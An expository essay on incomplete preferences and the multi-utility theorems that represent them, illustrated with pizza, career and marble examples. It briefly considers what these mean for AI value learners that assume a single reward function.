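# Incomplete preferences, sets of utility functions and subagent models of the mind

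## What does it mean for preferences to be incomplete?

In decision theory, a person has incomplete preferences when, for some pair of options, they prefer neither and are not indifferent between them. Standard models of choice rule this out by assuming that a person can rank any two options, and they go on to derive that choosing well means maximizing a single quantity, utility. Cailloux and Destercke (2018) observe in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* that work on artificial agents often makes the same assumption as work on people. The assumption matters in practice to AI alignment researchers, who want systems that do what people want, because a system that learns someone's preferences needs some way to represent pairs of options that the person does not rank.

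### Preference and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a person's comparative evaluation, such as rating X above Y. Logicians usually start from the weaker relation "at least as good as", written ≽, and use it to define strict preference and indifference. A person strictly prefers X to Y when X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not, and is indifferent between them when both hold.

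The relation ≽ is transitive if, whenever X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, X is also at least as good as Z. It is complete if, for any X and Y, at least one of X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X holds. A person with complete preferences therefore either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Preferences are incomplete if, for some X and Y, neither X ≽ Y nor Y ≽ X holds.

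The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump" argument. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay for a series of swaps that leaves them with the original item and less money. It is disputed whether incomplete preferences also allow a money pump. Completeness is harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman choosing among five objects who knows that she likes the first one best. She doesn't need to rank the other four, and may never do so. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who doubted that rationality requires a definite comparison between every pair of prospects.

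A utility function assigns a number to each option so that one option gets a higher number than another exactly when the person prefers it, and the same number exactly when the person is indifferent. If there are finitely many options and the preferences are complete and transitive, such a function always exists, because we can rank the options from worst to best, giving tied options the same rank, and use the ranks as the numbers. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2, 3 works as well as 1, 2, 300. Conversely, any preferences that a utility function represents must be complete, because for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.

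When choices involve risk, the options are lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a fair coin flip between an outcome with utility 10 and an outcome with utility 4 has an expected utility of 7. The sizes of the utilities now matter, and it is not obvious that a person's preferences could determine them.

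In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem that, in its modern form, places four conditions on a person's preferences between lotteries. The first two are completeness and transitivity. The third is independence, which Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* explains with coin flips. Suppose one arrangement gives you game A on heads and game C on tails, and another gives you B on heads and the same C on tails. They differ only in whether heads gives you A or B, so you should rank them as you rank A and B. The fourth condition, continuity, requires that if you prefer A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to you as B. Anyone who meets all four conditions ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function, which is unique except for the choice of a zero point and a unit.

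Completeness goes into this theorem as a premise. Nothing in the proof gives a reason to think that anyone's preferences are complete.

### Telling a gap from indifference

Someone who cannot choose between two options might be indifferent between them or might have incomplete preferences. To tell which, philosophers improve one option slightly and ask whether the person now prefers it.

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells it. A person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the legal career paid slightly more, the person would prefer it to the original legal career. If they had been indifferent between the original legal career and music, transitivity would then require them to prefer the better-paid legal career to music too. But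 someone torn between law and music may well still not prefer law after the raise, which means they were not indifferent to begin with.

You are *indifferent* between two options if you have no preference between them but any small improvement to one would make you prefer it. With two identical tins of tomatoes, a penny off either one is enough. You have a *preferential gap* if you would still have no preference after a small improvement to either option. Bradley's *Pick the sugar* gives the example of a scuba holiday and a safari, with $50 of spending money that can be added to either. You prefer each holiday with the money to the same holiday without it, but adding the $50 to either one still doesn't make you prefer it to the other.

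A large enough improvement can close a preferential gap. Lederman describes a woman, Mira, who owns five marbles and five matchsticks and loves them for different reasons. She can't decide whether to trade two marbles for four matchsticks, and she still can't decide when offered five, although that is a better deal. But she gladly gives up one matchstick for a hundred marbles. Mira regularly makes trade-offs between marbles and matchsticks at extreme exchange rates, and her preferences are incomplete only at some rates in between.

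The test relies on transitivity and can go wrong. Suppose there is a row of coffee cups, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, and a drinker who likes coffee unsweetened but can only taste a difference of a hundred grains or more. (The row of cups is an old example against the transitivity of indifference; the threshold is added here.) She has no preference between the cup with 60 grains and the cup with 120. If the 120-grain cup is replaced with an unsweetened one, an improvement she can taste, she still has no preference between it and the 60-grain cup. Her inability to taste small differences makes this look like a gap in her preferences. A larger improvement distinguishes the two cases. If two cups taste the same to her, improving one by twice the smallest amount she can taste always produces a preference, whereas the lawyer-clarinettist may remain undecided even when a raise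 too large to overlook is doubled.

Mandler (2025) offers a test that does not require anyone to construct an improved option. When a person prefers neither of two options, the person is indifferent between them if everything better than one is also better than the other, and everything worse than one is also worse than the other. Otherwise, the person has a gap. Law and music fail the condition for indifference because the better-paid legal career is better than the original legal career but not better than the music career. Classical economic theory implies that indifference should be rare, yet people very often cannot rank two things. On Mandler's account, most of those cases are gaps.

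### Four readings of a gap

Philosophers disagree about what a gap is. Raz thought the two careers were incomparable, meaning that no positive relation of value holds between them. Chang, in *Hard Choices*, thinks they are comparable and stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". John Broome, in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability*, argues that all such cases are cases of vagueness. It can be unclear whether one life is better than another without any special relation between them, just as it can be unclear whether a reddish orange is redder than a certain purple. Some hold that the person has a complete ranking but has not discovered it. Bradley lists limited access to one's own preferences as one reason a preference relation might be incomplete.

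Chang replies to the appeal to ignorance with an example about dessert. Suppose the only question is whether lemon sorbet or apple pie tastes better to you right now. You try both, and neither tastes better. You add whipped cream to the pie, which improves it, but still neither tastes better than the other. You are the authority on how they taste to you, so there is hardly room for a hidden fact that you have missed. This seems right for desserts but is less convincing for careers, since nobody can sample two careers in turn, and Chang has to extrapolate from the easy cases to the weighty ones. She objects to the vagueness view because, if it were merely indeterminate what you should do, picking arbitrarily would always be fine and the choice would stop being hard. Broome would presumably answer that picking arbitrarily is fine in some hard choices.

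Most of what follows does not depend on settling this dispute, because the lawyer-clarinettist gives the same answers to the small-improvement test on all four readings. Bradley also sets aside the distinction between parity and incomparability, since an incomplete relation models both. But the reading matters for a system that tries to learn what someone wants. If gaps are ignorance, more data or better questions might uncover the missing ranking. If they are incomparability or parity, a system that fills the gap with a ranking attributes a preference to the person that they do not have.

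### Three pizzas

An example adapted from the blog post *Why Not Subagents?* shows what goes wrong when someone tries to fit one utility function to preferences with gaps. In the post, two friends, John and David, have to agree on a pizza. Here, the two sets of scores belong to one person with two concerns, such as a taste for strong flavours and a wish to order something that guests will eat.

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
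|---|---|---|---|
| First concern | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second concern | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the person prefers one pizza to another exactly when it scores higher on both concerns. They then prefer pepperoni to mushroom, because pepperoni scores higher on the first concern (2 to 1) and on the second (3 to 2). Anchovy scores higher than mushroom on the first concern (3 to 1) but lower on the second (1 to 2), so the person has no preference between them. They have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni for the same reason.

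The person's missing preferences cannot all be ties. If they were, anchovy would have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, so mushroom and pepperoni would have the same utility as each other. That contradicts the one preference the person definitely has. Mandler's test also rules out indifference between mushroom and anchovy. Pepperoni is better than mushroom but not better than anchovy, so mushroom and anchovy do not have the same things above them.

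The other obvious move is to combine the two scores into one. Give the first concern a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and the second the remaining weight, 1 − *w*. The combined scores are

- mushroom: 2 − *w*
- pepperoni: 3 − *w*
- anchovy: 1 + 2*w*

Pepperoni scores exactly one point above mushroom at every weight, which matches the person's preference. Anchovy's rank depends on the weight. It comes last when *w* is below 1/3, second when *w* is between 1/3 and 2/3, and first when *w* is above 2/3. It ties with mushroom at exactly 1/3 and with pepperoni at exactly 2/3. Every weight therefore gives anchovy a definite place in the order, and every place implies preferences that the person lacks. For example, equal weights give mushroom 1.5, pepperoni 2.5 and anchovy 2, which implies a preference for anchovy over mushroom that isn't in the original description.

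According to *Why Not Subagents?*, treating a lack of preference as a tie fails whenever someone prefers B to A but has no preference between A and C or between B and C. If no three options are related this way, treating each lack of preference as a tie works, and a single utility function fits the person's preferences.

### Why learning systems usually assume one reward function

A *value learner* infers what a person wants from their choices or other behaviour. An *assistance game* is a formal model of such a system helping a person. The person and the machine act in the same situation and share one reward function, but only the person knows the function at the start, so the machine has to infer it from what the person does. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome, or to each step on the way, and the total serves as utility. Both models usually assume a single reward function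 because standard planning methods need one number by which to compare any two courses of action.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, points out that a global reward function can exist only if completeness holds. He gives the example of self-driving cars, whose planning software typically adds up safety, comfort, progress and energy use, with weights that engineers tune in test scenarios. This weighted sum always produces a ranking of the options. One alternative is to list every option that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another (the Pareto front), but Wang shows that this list does not identify gaps in a person's preferences either. The person may be indifferent between two options on the list, or may overwhelmingly prefer one to the other. Wang's argument concerns agents that optimize explicit objectives, and he grants that it does not apply directly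 to large language models.

A value learner can be uncertain which reward function is right without allowing for gaps in the person's preferences. In an assistance game, an uncertain learner assumes that one function is correct and acts on the average over the candidates. If it gives even odds to the two rows of the pizza table, it expects 1.5 from mushroom, 2 from anchovy and 2.5 from pepperoni, the same figures as with equal weights. So it will swap a mushroom pizza for an anchovy one on behalf of someone who has no preference between them.

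## How can a set of utility functions represent incomplete preferences?

In the pizza example, every way of weighting the two concerns ranks anchovy against the other two pizzas, although the person has no preference between anchovy and either of them. A set of utility functions avoids this by giving each concern its own function. One pizza counts as at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high on both functions, so the person has no preference between two pizzas when each scores higher on a different one. Economists have proved that sets of utility functions can represent any preferences over lotteries that meet suitable versions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions other than completeness. The first theory of choice without completeness, however, used a single function.

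### One function that respects every preference

Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded in 1944 that a person may not always be able to decide which of two alternatives they prefer. As Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) recall in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, they expected a theory without completeness to need "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", and they did not work one out. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, made do with one dimension. He looked for a function, which later writers call an *Aumann utility*, that satisfies two conditions:

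- If the person strictly prefers lottery p to lottery q, then p has the higher expected utility.
- If the person is indifferent between p and q, then they have the same expected utility.

An Aumann utility can rank two lotteries in any way if a person has a gap between them. In the pizza example, every weighted sum that gives both concerns some weight is an Aumann utility.

An Aumann utility is good enough for picking something from a menu. The person prefers nothing else on the menu to the option with the highest expected utility, because anything they preferred would have a higher expected utility. With equal weights you would order pepperoni, and with nine tenths of the weight on the first concern you would order anchovy. The person prefers nothing on the menu to either of these. No weighting leads you to order mushroom, because the person prefers pepperoni to it.

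But you can't recover the preferences from an Aumann utility. Someone who sees only the scores for equal weights can't tell whether the person prefers anchovy to mushroom or has a gap between them, because a person with complete preferences could have the same scores.

Aumann (1964) published a correction under the same title because one of his theorems about when such a function exists was false as stated. The theorem does hold if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, as in the pizza example, or under a stronger version of one of his other assumptions.

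### Choices without risk

A *multi-utility representation* is a set of utility functions such that one option is at least as good as another exactly when it scores at least as high under every function in the set. The other relations follow from this one. The person strictly prefers X to Y if X scores at least as high under every function and higher under at least one. They are indifferent if X and Y tie under every function. They have a gap if X scores higher under one function and Y scores higher under another. (The pizza example originally required a higher score on both concerns for a preference. For the three pizzas, the two rules agree.)

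When no risk is involved, such a set exists for any preferences that are transitive and count each option as at least as good as itself. Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon (2024), in *Partial Representations of Orderings*, credit this result to Evren and Ok (2011). It has a short proof. Give each option its own function, which assigns 1 to that option and to everything at least as good as it, and 0 to everything else. For the pizzas this gives three functions:

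| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom's function | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pepperoni's function | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Anchovy's function | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose Y is at least as good as Z. If an option's function gives Z a 1, then Z is at least as good as that option. By transitivity, so is Y, so Y also gets a 1. Now suppose Y is not at least as good as Z. Then Z's function gives Z a 1 and Y a 0. The functions therefore reproduce the preferences exactly.

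This method uses three functions for the pizzas, although two are enough. Ok (2002) studied when a finite number of functions is enough, and mathematicians call the smallest sufficient number the dimension of the order. Evren and Ok also studied when the functions can be continuous, which is not always possible. Continuity means that very similar options get very similar scores.

A set of utility functions can represent preferences only if they are transitive. It cannot represent the preferences of a coffee drinker who finds each cup as good as the next, because she cannot taste the few grains of sugar by which they differ, yet prefers the first cup to the last. Bosi and colleagues handle such cases with functions that assign no score to some options.

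This theorem assumes very little, but its functions record little more than the order. It doesn't matter whether anchovy scores 3 or 300 on the first concern. When the options are lotteries, the size of the scores does matter, and the corresponding theorem is much harder to prove.

### The theorem for lotteries

Dubra and colleagues consider preferences over all lotteries on a set of outcomes X. They assume that X is a compact metric space, which means roughly that there is a distance between any two outcomes and that every infinite sequence of outcomes has a subsequence that converges to some outcome in X. Any finite set of outcomes qualifies. The set of all amounts of money from zero up to some maximum also qualifies, but it would not without the maximum.

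The relation ≽ has to be transitive and to count each lottery as at least as good as itself. It also has to satisfy two axioms:

- *Independence.* If p ≽ q, then for any lottery r and any λ between 0 and 1, λp + (1 − λ)r ≽ λq + (1 − λ)r.
- *Continuity.* If a sequence of lotteries pₙ approaches p, another sequence qₙ approaches q, and pₙ ≽ qₙ for every n, then p ≽ q.

The theorem is that ≽ meets these conditions exactly when some closed and convex set U of continuous utility functions on X represents it. In symbols,

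p ≽ q exactly when E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

where p and q can be any two lotteries and E_p(u) is the expected value of u under p.

The continuity axiom differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which requires that if you prefer A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. People with gaps can violate that condition. Let B be a lottery with a 40% chance of mushroom, a 50% chance of pepperoni and a 10% chance of anchovy. Its expected score is 1.7 on the first concern and 2.4 on the second, so the person prefers pepperoni to B and B to mushroom. A gamble between pepperoni and mushroom must give a 70% chance of pepperoni to match B on the first concern, but a 40% chance to match it on the second. No such gamble matches B on both, and when the chance of pepperoni is between 40% and 70%, the person has a gap between the gamble and B.

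The proof of the theorem uses changes from one lottery to another. A change from q to p takes probability away from some outcomes and gives it to others. For example, changing a mushroom pizza to a pepperoni one is (−1, +1, 0), with the outcomes in the order mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy. A change is acceptable if it leads to something at least as good. The axioms imply that only the direction of a change matters, so a person who accepts changing mushroom to pepperoni will also accept moving a tenth of a chance from mushroom to pepperoni, whatever lottery they start from. The axioms also imply that the sum of two acceptable changes is acceptable. The acceptable changes therefore form a convex cone, a wedge with its tip at "no change". The wedge includes its edges because of continuity and the compactness of X.

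A change that the person does not accept, such as mushroom to anchovy, lies outside the wedge. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat boundary can run through the tip so that the whole wedge is on one side and the unacceptable change is strictly on the other. This boundary corresponds to a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Under this function, no acceptable change lowers expected utility, but the unacceptable one does. The second concern is an example, since it gives mushroom 2 and anchovy 1. The set U contains functions like this for all of the unacceptable changes.

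With three outcomes, the wedge is an angle in a plane, and two utility functions are enough to define its edges. With four outcomes, the wedge is three-dimensional and can be a round cone, which no finite set of utility functions can define.

The theorem holds for finite sets of outcomes but can fail for infinite ones. Dubra and colleagues left open whether it holds for lotteries with finitely many prizes when the prizes come from an arbitrary set. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, showed that it does if the set of prizes is finite or countable, and that it fails for every uncountable set. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) found a similar division for a different continuity axiom, which is sufficient if the space of lotteries has countable dimension but not otherwise.

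The theorem also implies that an Aumann utility always exists under these axioms, because one can build it from U by adding up functions in the set, scaled down so that the sum stays finite. For the pizzas, adding the utilities for the two concerns gives mushroom 3, pepperoni 5 and anchovy 4. The sum loses the information about gaps that the set contained.

### How much of the set do preferences determine?

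Different sets of functions can represent the same preferences. You can multiply any function in the set by a positive number or add a constant to it without changing the preferences represented. You can also add to the set the sum of two functions already in it, or the limit of a sequence of them. Dubra and colleagues prove that two sets represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same closed convex cone, once all constant functions are included. When U contains a single function, this is the familiar result that utility is unique except for its zero point and unit.

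For example, suppose the person choosing a pizza has a third concern, on which each pizza's score is the average of its first two scores (1.5, 2.5 and 2). Any lottery that does at least as well as another on the first two concerns also does at least as well on their average, so the third concern makes no difference to the person's preferences. Nobody could tell from those preferences whether the person has two concerns or three.

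But the average can't replace one of the original concerns. If we keep the first concern and the average but drop the second concern, anchovy beats mushroom on both (3 to 1 and 2 to 1.5), so the agent prefers anchovy and the preferential gap disappears. The functions at the edges of the cone determine the preferences, so the ones in between are redundant.

Each completion of the person's preferences over the three pizzas comes from some weighting of the two concerns. As the weight *w* on the first concern rises, the order changes at the two points where anchovy ties with another pizza:

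| Weight on the first concern | Completion, best first |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom |
| Above 2/3 | Anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom |

The table lists every way to rank the three pizzas without ties while keeping pepperoni above mushroom. The only preference all three orders share is pepperoni over mushroom, which is the one the person started with.

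Whether equal weights favour anchovy over mushroom depends on the units of each concern, which the person's preferences don't fix, so equal weights are not a neutral choice among these completions. By the theorem, we can multiply the second concern by ten, so that it scores mushroom 20, pepperoni 30 and anchovy 10, without changing any of the person's preferences. The thresholds then move to 5/6 and 20/21, and equal weights, which used to put anchovy above mushroom, now rank them the other way round.

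Maximizing a single function from the set can also lead to the wrong choice. Suppose there is also a burnt anchovy pizza that scores 3 on the first concern, like the ordinary anchovy pizza, and 0 on the second. The person prefers the unburnt one, but someone who maximized only the first concern might order the burnt one, because the two tie. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, points out that the sets in Dubra and colleagues' theorem typically include functions like this, which give equal scores to some options even though the person strictly prefers one of them. He describes the preferences that can be represented by a compact set of Aumann utilities instead. These preferences must satisfy a different continuity condition, and except in special cases they cannot also satisfy Dubra and colleagues' condition.

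Even with a set of that kind, going through the weights one at a time can miss options that the person might reasonably choose. For example, the menu might also include a ham pizza that scores 2.2 on the first concern and 1.8 on the second. The person prefers no other pizza to it, since pepperoni is worse on the first concern and anchovy is worse on the second. Yet ham doesn't come first at any weight. Pepperoni beats it whenever *w* is below about 0.86, and anchovy beats it whenever *w* is above 0.5. This happens because a coin flip between pepperoni and anchovy has expected scores of 2.5 and 2, higher than ham's on both concerns. Evren's stricter standard of rational choice rules out ham for this reason, even on a menu that doesn't offer the coin flip.

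### Gaps in beliefs and gaps in tastes

So far the probabilities have been known, and gaps in a person's preferences have come only from what they want. Gaps can also arise because the person doesn't know how likely something is. Truman Bewley modelled this in 1986 with one utility function and a set of probability distributions. In his model, a person prefers one bet to another when it has the higher expected utility under every distribution in the set.

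Suppose a ticket pays $10 if it rains tomorrow. The buyer cares only about money, and for sums this small each dollar is worth the same to her. She thinks the chance of rain could be anything from 30% to 60%, so the ticket's expected value could be anything from $3 to $6. She prefers the ticket to $2 and prefers $7 to the ticket, but she has no preference between the ticket and $4.50. Adding ten cents to either option doesn't give her one, so by the small-improvement test she has a gap, even though her desires don't conflict.

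Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, call her condition "indecisiveness in beliefs" and contrast it with "indecisiveness in tastes", where she has a single probability distribution and a set of utility functions. They give axioms for indecisiveness in tastes. Galaabaatar and Karni (2013) allow both at once, with several probability distributions and several utility functions.

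Anyone who wants to help needs to know whether a gap in someone's preferences comes from beliefs or tastes, because a good weather forecast could close the ticket buyer's gap but won't help someone choose between pepperoni and anchovy. In simple cases the source is easy to identify. Beliefs about the weather can't be the problem when the options are two pizzas on the table, and tastes probably aren't when the options are two tickets that pay the same sum on different events.

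In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) removed completeness from a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty and obtained a convex set of *state-dependent* expected utilities, in which the value of an outcome can vary with the circumstances. An umbrella is worth more in the rain, for example. A large number assigned to having an umbrella in the rain might mean that rain is likely or that umbrellas are very useful in it, and the number alone doesn't show which. Nau proves that at least one member of the set separates into a probability distribution and a utility function, but the others need not.

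### Taking the sugar

A set of utility functions has a consequence for gambles that many philosophers reject. It comes up even when everyone knows the probabilities. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, considers someone who has a gap between A and B that survives a small improvement ("sweetening") to either one. Take the person who is torn between law and music, and offer them two gambles on a fair coin:

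| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gamble | Law | Music |
| Sweetened gamble | Music with a small raise | Law with a small raise |

The expected utility of the sweetened gamble exceeds that of the plain one by half of what the raise adds to law plus half of what it adds to music. As long as every function in the set gives the raise some value, the sweetened gamble is better under every function, and the person should prefer it. But if the coin lands heads, the plain gamble gives them law and the sweetened one gives them better-paid music. If it lands tails, the plain gamble gives them music and the sweetened one gives them better-paid law. They have no preference between the two outcomes in either case, so they know in advance that the sweetened gamble won't get them anything they prefer to what the plain one would have given them.

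In Dubra and colleagues' theorem, a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. The plain gamble is "half law, half music", whichever career goes with heads. This definition already favours the sweetened gamble, because the argument against preferring it depends on what happens on each side of the coin.

In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) state the principles behind the two answers. *Stochastic Dominance* says, in effect, that you should prefer one gamble to another if it gives you the same chances of outcomes you prefer, so it requires you to take the sugar. *Statewise Maximality* says that if, however things turn out, you may lack a preference for one gamble's outcome over the other's, then you may also lack a preference for that gamble over the other, so it permits you to leave the sugar. Miriam Schoenfield defended a version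 of Statewise Maximality in 2014.

One argument for leaving the sugar is that you would have no preference for the sweetened gamble if you knew how the coin had landed, and you may share the attitude of your better-informed self. Francis and Gustafsson reply that this kind of deference fails in ordinary cases. Suppose one gamble gives you a treat on heads and another gives you the same treat on tails. You should be indifferent between them now, even though you would not be if you knew how the coin had landed.

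Another argument is that gambles matter only because of the outcomes they lead to, so nothing can favour a gamble that is certain not to lead to an outcome you prefer. Francis and Gustafsson first take this to mean that cases in which you have a gap count for nothing either way, so that a gamble is better if it wins in one case and has a gap in the rest. This leads to a cycle. Suppose you prefer A+ to A and have a gap between B and either of them, and consider three gambles on three equally likely states:

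| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | A+ | B | A |
| Second gamble | A | A+ | B |
| Third gamble | B | A | A+ |

In state 1, you prefer the first gamble's prize to the second's, and in the other two states there is a preferential gap between their prizes. In the same way, you prefer the second gamble's prize to the third's in state 2, and the third's to the first's in state 3. You would prefer the first gamble to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, although all three give you the same chances of the same prizes.

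They prefer to look at what favours each outcome. Suppose law pays better and music is more fulfilling. In Hare's case, each gamble gives an even chance of the more fulfilling career, so fulfilment favours neither. Pay favours the sweetened gamble, since it adds a raise whichever career the person gets, and nothing favours the other gamble.

Francis and Gustafsson also have a direct argument. Someone is *coin-flip indifferent* between X and Y if it makes no difference to them which prize goes with heads. Francis and Gustafsson first show that this relation is transitive. Suppose someone is coin-flip indifferent between X and Y and between Y and Z, and three equally likely states pay X, Z and Y. Exchanging X and Y gives Y, Z, X. Exchanging Y and Z then gives Z, Y, X, and exchanging X and Y again gives Z, X, Y. Each exchange leaves one state unchanged, and by the Sure-Thing Principle the person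 can ignore that state, so they are indifferent to each exchange and hence to all three together. Together, the exchanges only swap X and Z, so the person is coin-flip indifferent between X and Z.

Let X be an apple, Y poison and Z an orange. An apple is better than poison in every way, so in a coin-flip gamble between them, it shouldn't matter to you whether heads or tails gives you the poison. The same goes for an orange and poison. By transitivity, the same is true of an apple and an orange, even if you have a preferential gap between them. If this holds for law and music too, the plain gamble is exactly as good as one that gives music on heads and law on tails. The sweetened gamble is better than that one whichever way the coin lands.

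Francis and Gustafsson acknowledge that the premise about poison is close to what they want to prove. But it concerns only prizes you can compare, and Statewise Maximality raises no difficulty for those. To leave the sugar, you would have to give up transitivity or the Sure-Thing Principle, or care which side of the coin the poison is on. Taking the sugar seems easier to accept than any of these.

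Hare's own rule for such choices is prospectism. *Ensemble prospectism* (2017) proposes a refinement that uses the rankings produced by all coherent completions of a person's preferences.

### A harder gamble

Lederman's "Hard Game" is a gamble that is more difficult to accept. Mira could not decide whether to trade two marbles for four matchsticks, and she is just as undecided about trading two matchsticks for four marbles. In the Hard Game, a coin flip determines which of these trades she makes.

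A set of utility functions can represent everything we know about Mira's preferences. Each function counts a matchstick as 1 and a marble as *r*, with *r* ranging from 1/3 to 3 across the set. Giving two marbles for four matchsticks loses her 2 at *r* = 3 but gains her more than 3 at *r* = 1/3, so she has a gap. A fifth matchstick doesn't close it, because she still loses 1 at *r* = 3. Giving one matchstick for a hundred marbles is a gain at every value of *r*. The Hard Game is also a gain at every value, because it brings her one matchstick and one marble on average, which is worth 1 + *r*. The set therefore implies that she prefers playing the game to keeping what she has, even though she doesn't prefer either of its two prizes to keeping what she has.

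Lederman finds this preference bizarre. Mira is stuck when offered both trades, yet her choice is supposed to be clear when she is offered a coin flip between them instead, even though she has no special liking for coin flips. He thinks the average leaves out the important fact that she can only win a lot of one thing by losing some of the other. He proposes *Negative Dominance*, the principle that if you prefer one gamble to another, you must prefer some prize of the first to some prize of the second.

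He also shows a drawback of keeping that principle. Suppose Mira rolls a four-sided die. She gains four matchsticks on a one, loses four matchsticks on a two, gains four marbles on a three, and loses four marbles on a four. Each marble is worth as much to her as the last, the same goes for matchsticks, and she neither likes nor dislikes risk. An even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks is therefore worth nothing to her, and likewise for marbles. By Independence, the die game is worth nothing to her either. The game improves if she also gains four marbles on a two and four matchsticks on a four, so she should then prefer playing it to keeping what she has.

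But the improved die game is equivalent to the Hard Game. On a one or a four, Mira gets four matchsticks and loses either no marbles or four, an average of two. On a two or a three, she gets four marbles and loses either four matchsticks or none, again an average of two. These are the two prizes of the Hard Game. Anyone who wants to allow Mira not to prefer the game has to reject Independence or one of the other steps, and Lederman develops a theory that rejects Independence.

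Francis and Gustafsson would give up Negative Dominance. They imagine a choice between a job offer with $160,000 a year and 35 days of holiday, and a coin flip between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. On average the coin flip gives $150,000 and 30 days, which is worse on both counts. It seems reasonable to prefer the sure offer, even for someone who does not prefer it to either of the other packages. The example is persuasive, but some of its appeal may come from a dislike of gambling with one's salary. Francis and Gustafsson stipulate that the person values money and holidays linearly, but readers may not set their own caution aside. In the Hard Game, caution has the opposite effect.

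Hare's case doesn't raise this problem. The sweetened gamble could result in a better-paid law career, which the person prefers to the ordinary law career that the plain gamble could result in, so Negative Dominance allows them to choose the sweetened gamble. Someone could consistently choose it and still have no preference for the Hard Game, and that may well be the most natural reaction to the two cases. But if Mira reacted this way, no set of utility functions could represent her preferences, because every such representation satisfies Independence.

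## Do people's choices show incomplete preferences?

Mira and the lawyer-clarinettist are invented, and it is hard to tell whether real people have preferences like theirs. Danan, in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, points out that when someone is made to choose between two options, their choice straightforwardly reveals a preference only if we already assume that their preferences are complete. Without that assumption, someone who picks law may prefer it, may be indifferent, or may have a preferential gap and have picked law because they had to pick something.

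Experimenters therefore look for other signs of a gap. Some give people a way to avoid choosing, such as a delay, a coin flip or an "I don't know" button, and see who uses it. Others look for people who contradict themselves. All these signs can have other causes. People may enjoy leaving things to chance, want to avoid the effort of thinking, or make mistakes. They may also have a complete ranking that they haven't worked out yet.

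### Comparing choices from several menus

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that choices alone can separate indecision from indifference if we observe enough of them. Their method uses a *choice function*, which gives, for each menu, all the options that the person finds acceptable. Suppose the person choosing a pizza accepts anything to which they prefer nothing else on the menu:

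| Menu | Acceptable |
|---|---|
| Mushroom, anchovy | Both |
| Mushroom, pepperoni | Pepperoni |
| Anchovy, pepperoni | Both |
| All three | Anchovy, pepperoni |

Adding pepperoni to the menu makes mushroom unacceptable but leaves anchovy acceptable. By Mandler's test, applied here to menus, the person therefore has a gap between mushroom and anchovy, though their choices from the first menu alone were consistent with indifference.

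The pizza choices violate the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, a standard assumption in economics. It implies that if mushroom is acceptable when anchovy is available, then mushroom is acceptable on every menu that includes it and on which anchovy is acceptable. Eliaz and Ok replace this with a weaker axiom. Suppose X is on a menu and, for each acceptable option Y on that menu, X is acceptable on some menu that includes both X and Y. Then X must be acceptable on the original menu too. This axiom doesn't require mushroom to be acceptable on the full menu, because mushroom is never acceptable when pepperoni is available. An incomplete preference relation can account for choices that satisfy the weaker axiom.

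People usually choose one item from a menu, which doesn't show what else they would have accepted. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, dealt with this by letting 138 people select several items from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most of them came close to maximizing a single utility function, and most were indifferent between at least two goods. So people who accept two options are sometimes indifferent between them, and experimenters can't count every such case as an incomplete preference.

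### Paying to postpone a choice

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, ran the small-improvement test with real money. People could commit to either a lottery or a sum of cash and receive a small bonus, or they could wait a week to decide. Someone who was indifferent would commit and take the bonus, so Danan and Ziegelmeyer inferred a gap in a person's preferences if that person turned down both improved options in order to wait. They concluded that people's preferences were "significantly incomplete".

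Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that this conclusion assumes a link between having a gap in one's preferences and wanting to keep one's options open, though either can occur without the other. Someone who prefers the cash today may still wait in case they feel differently next week, and someone who expects to be just as torn next week has no reason to give up the bonus by waiting.

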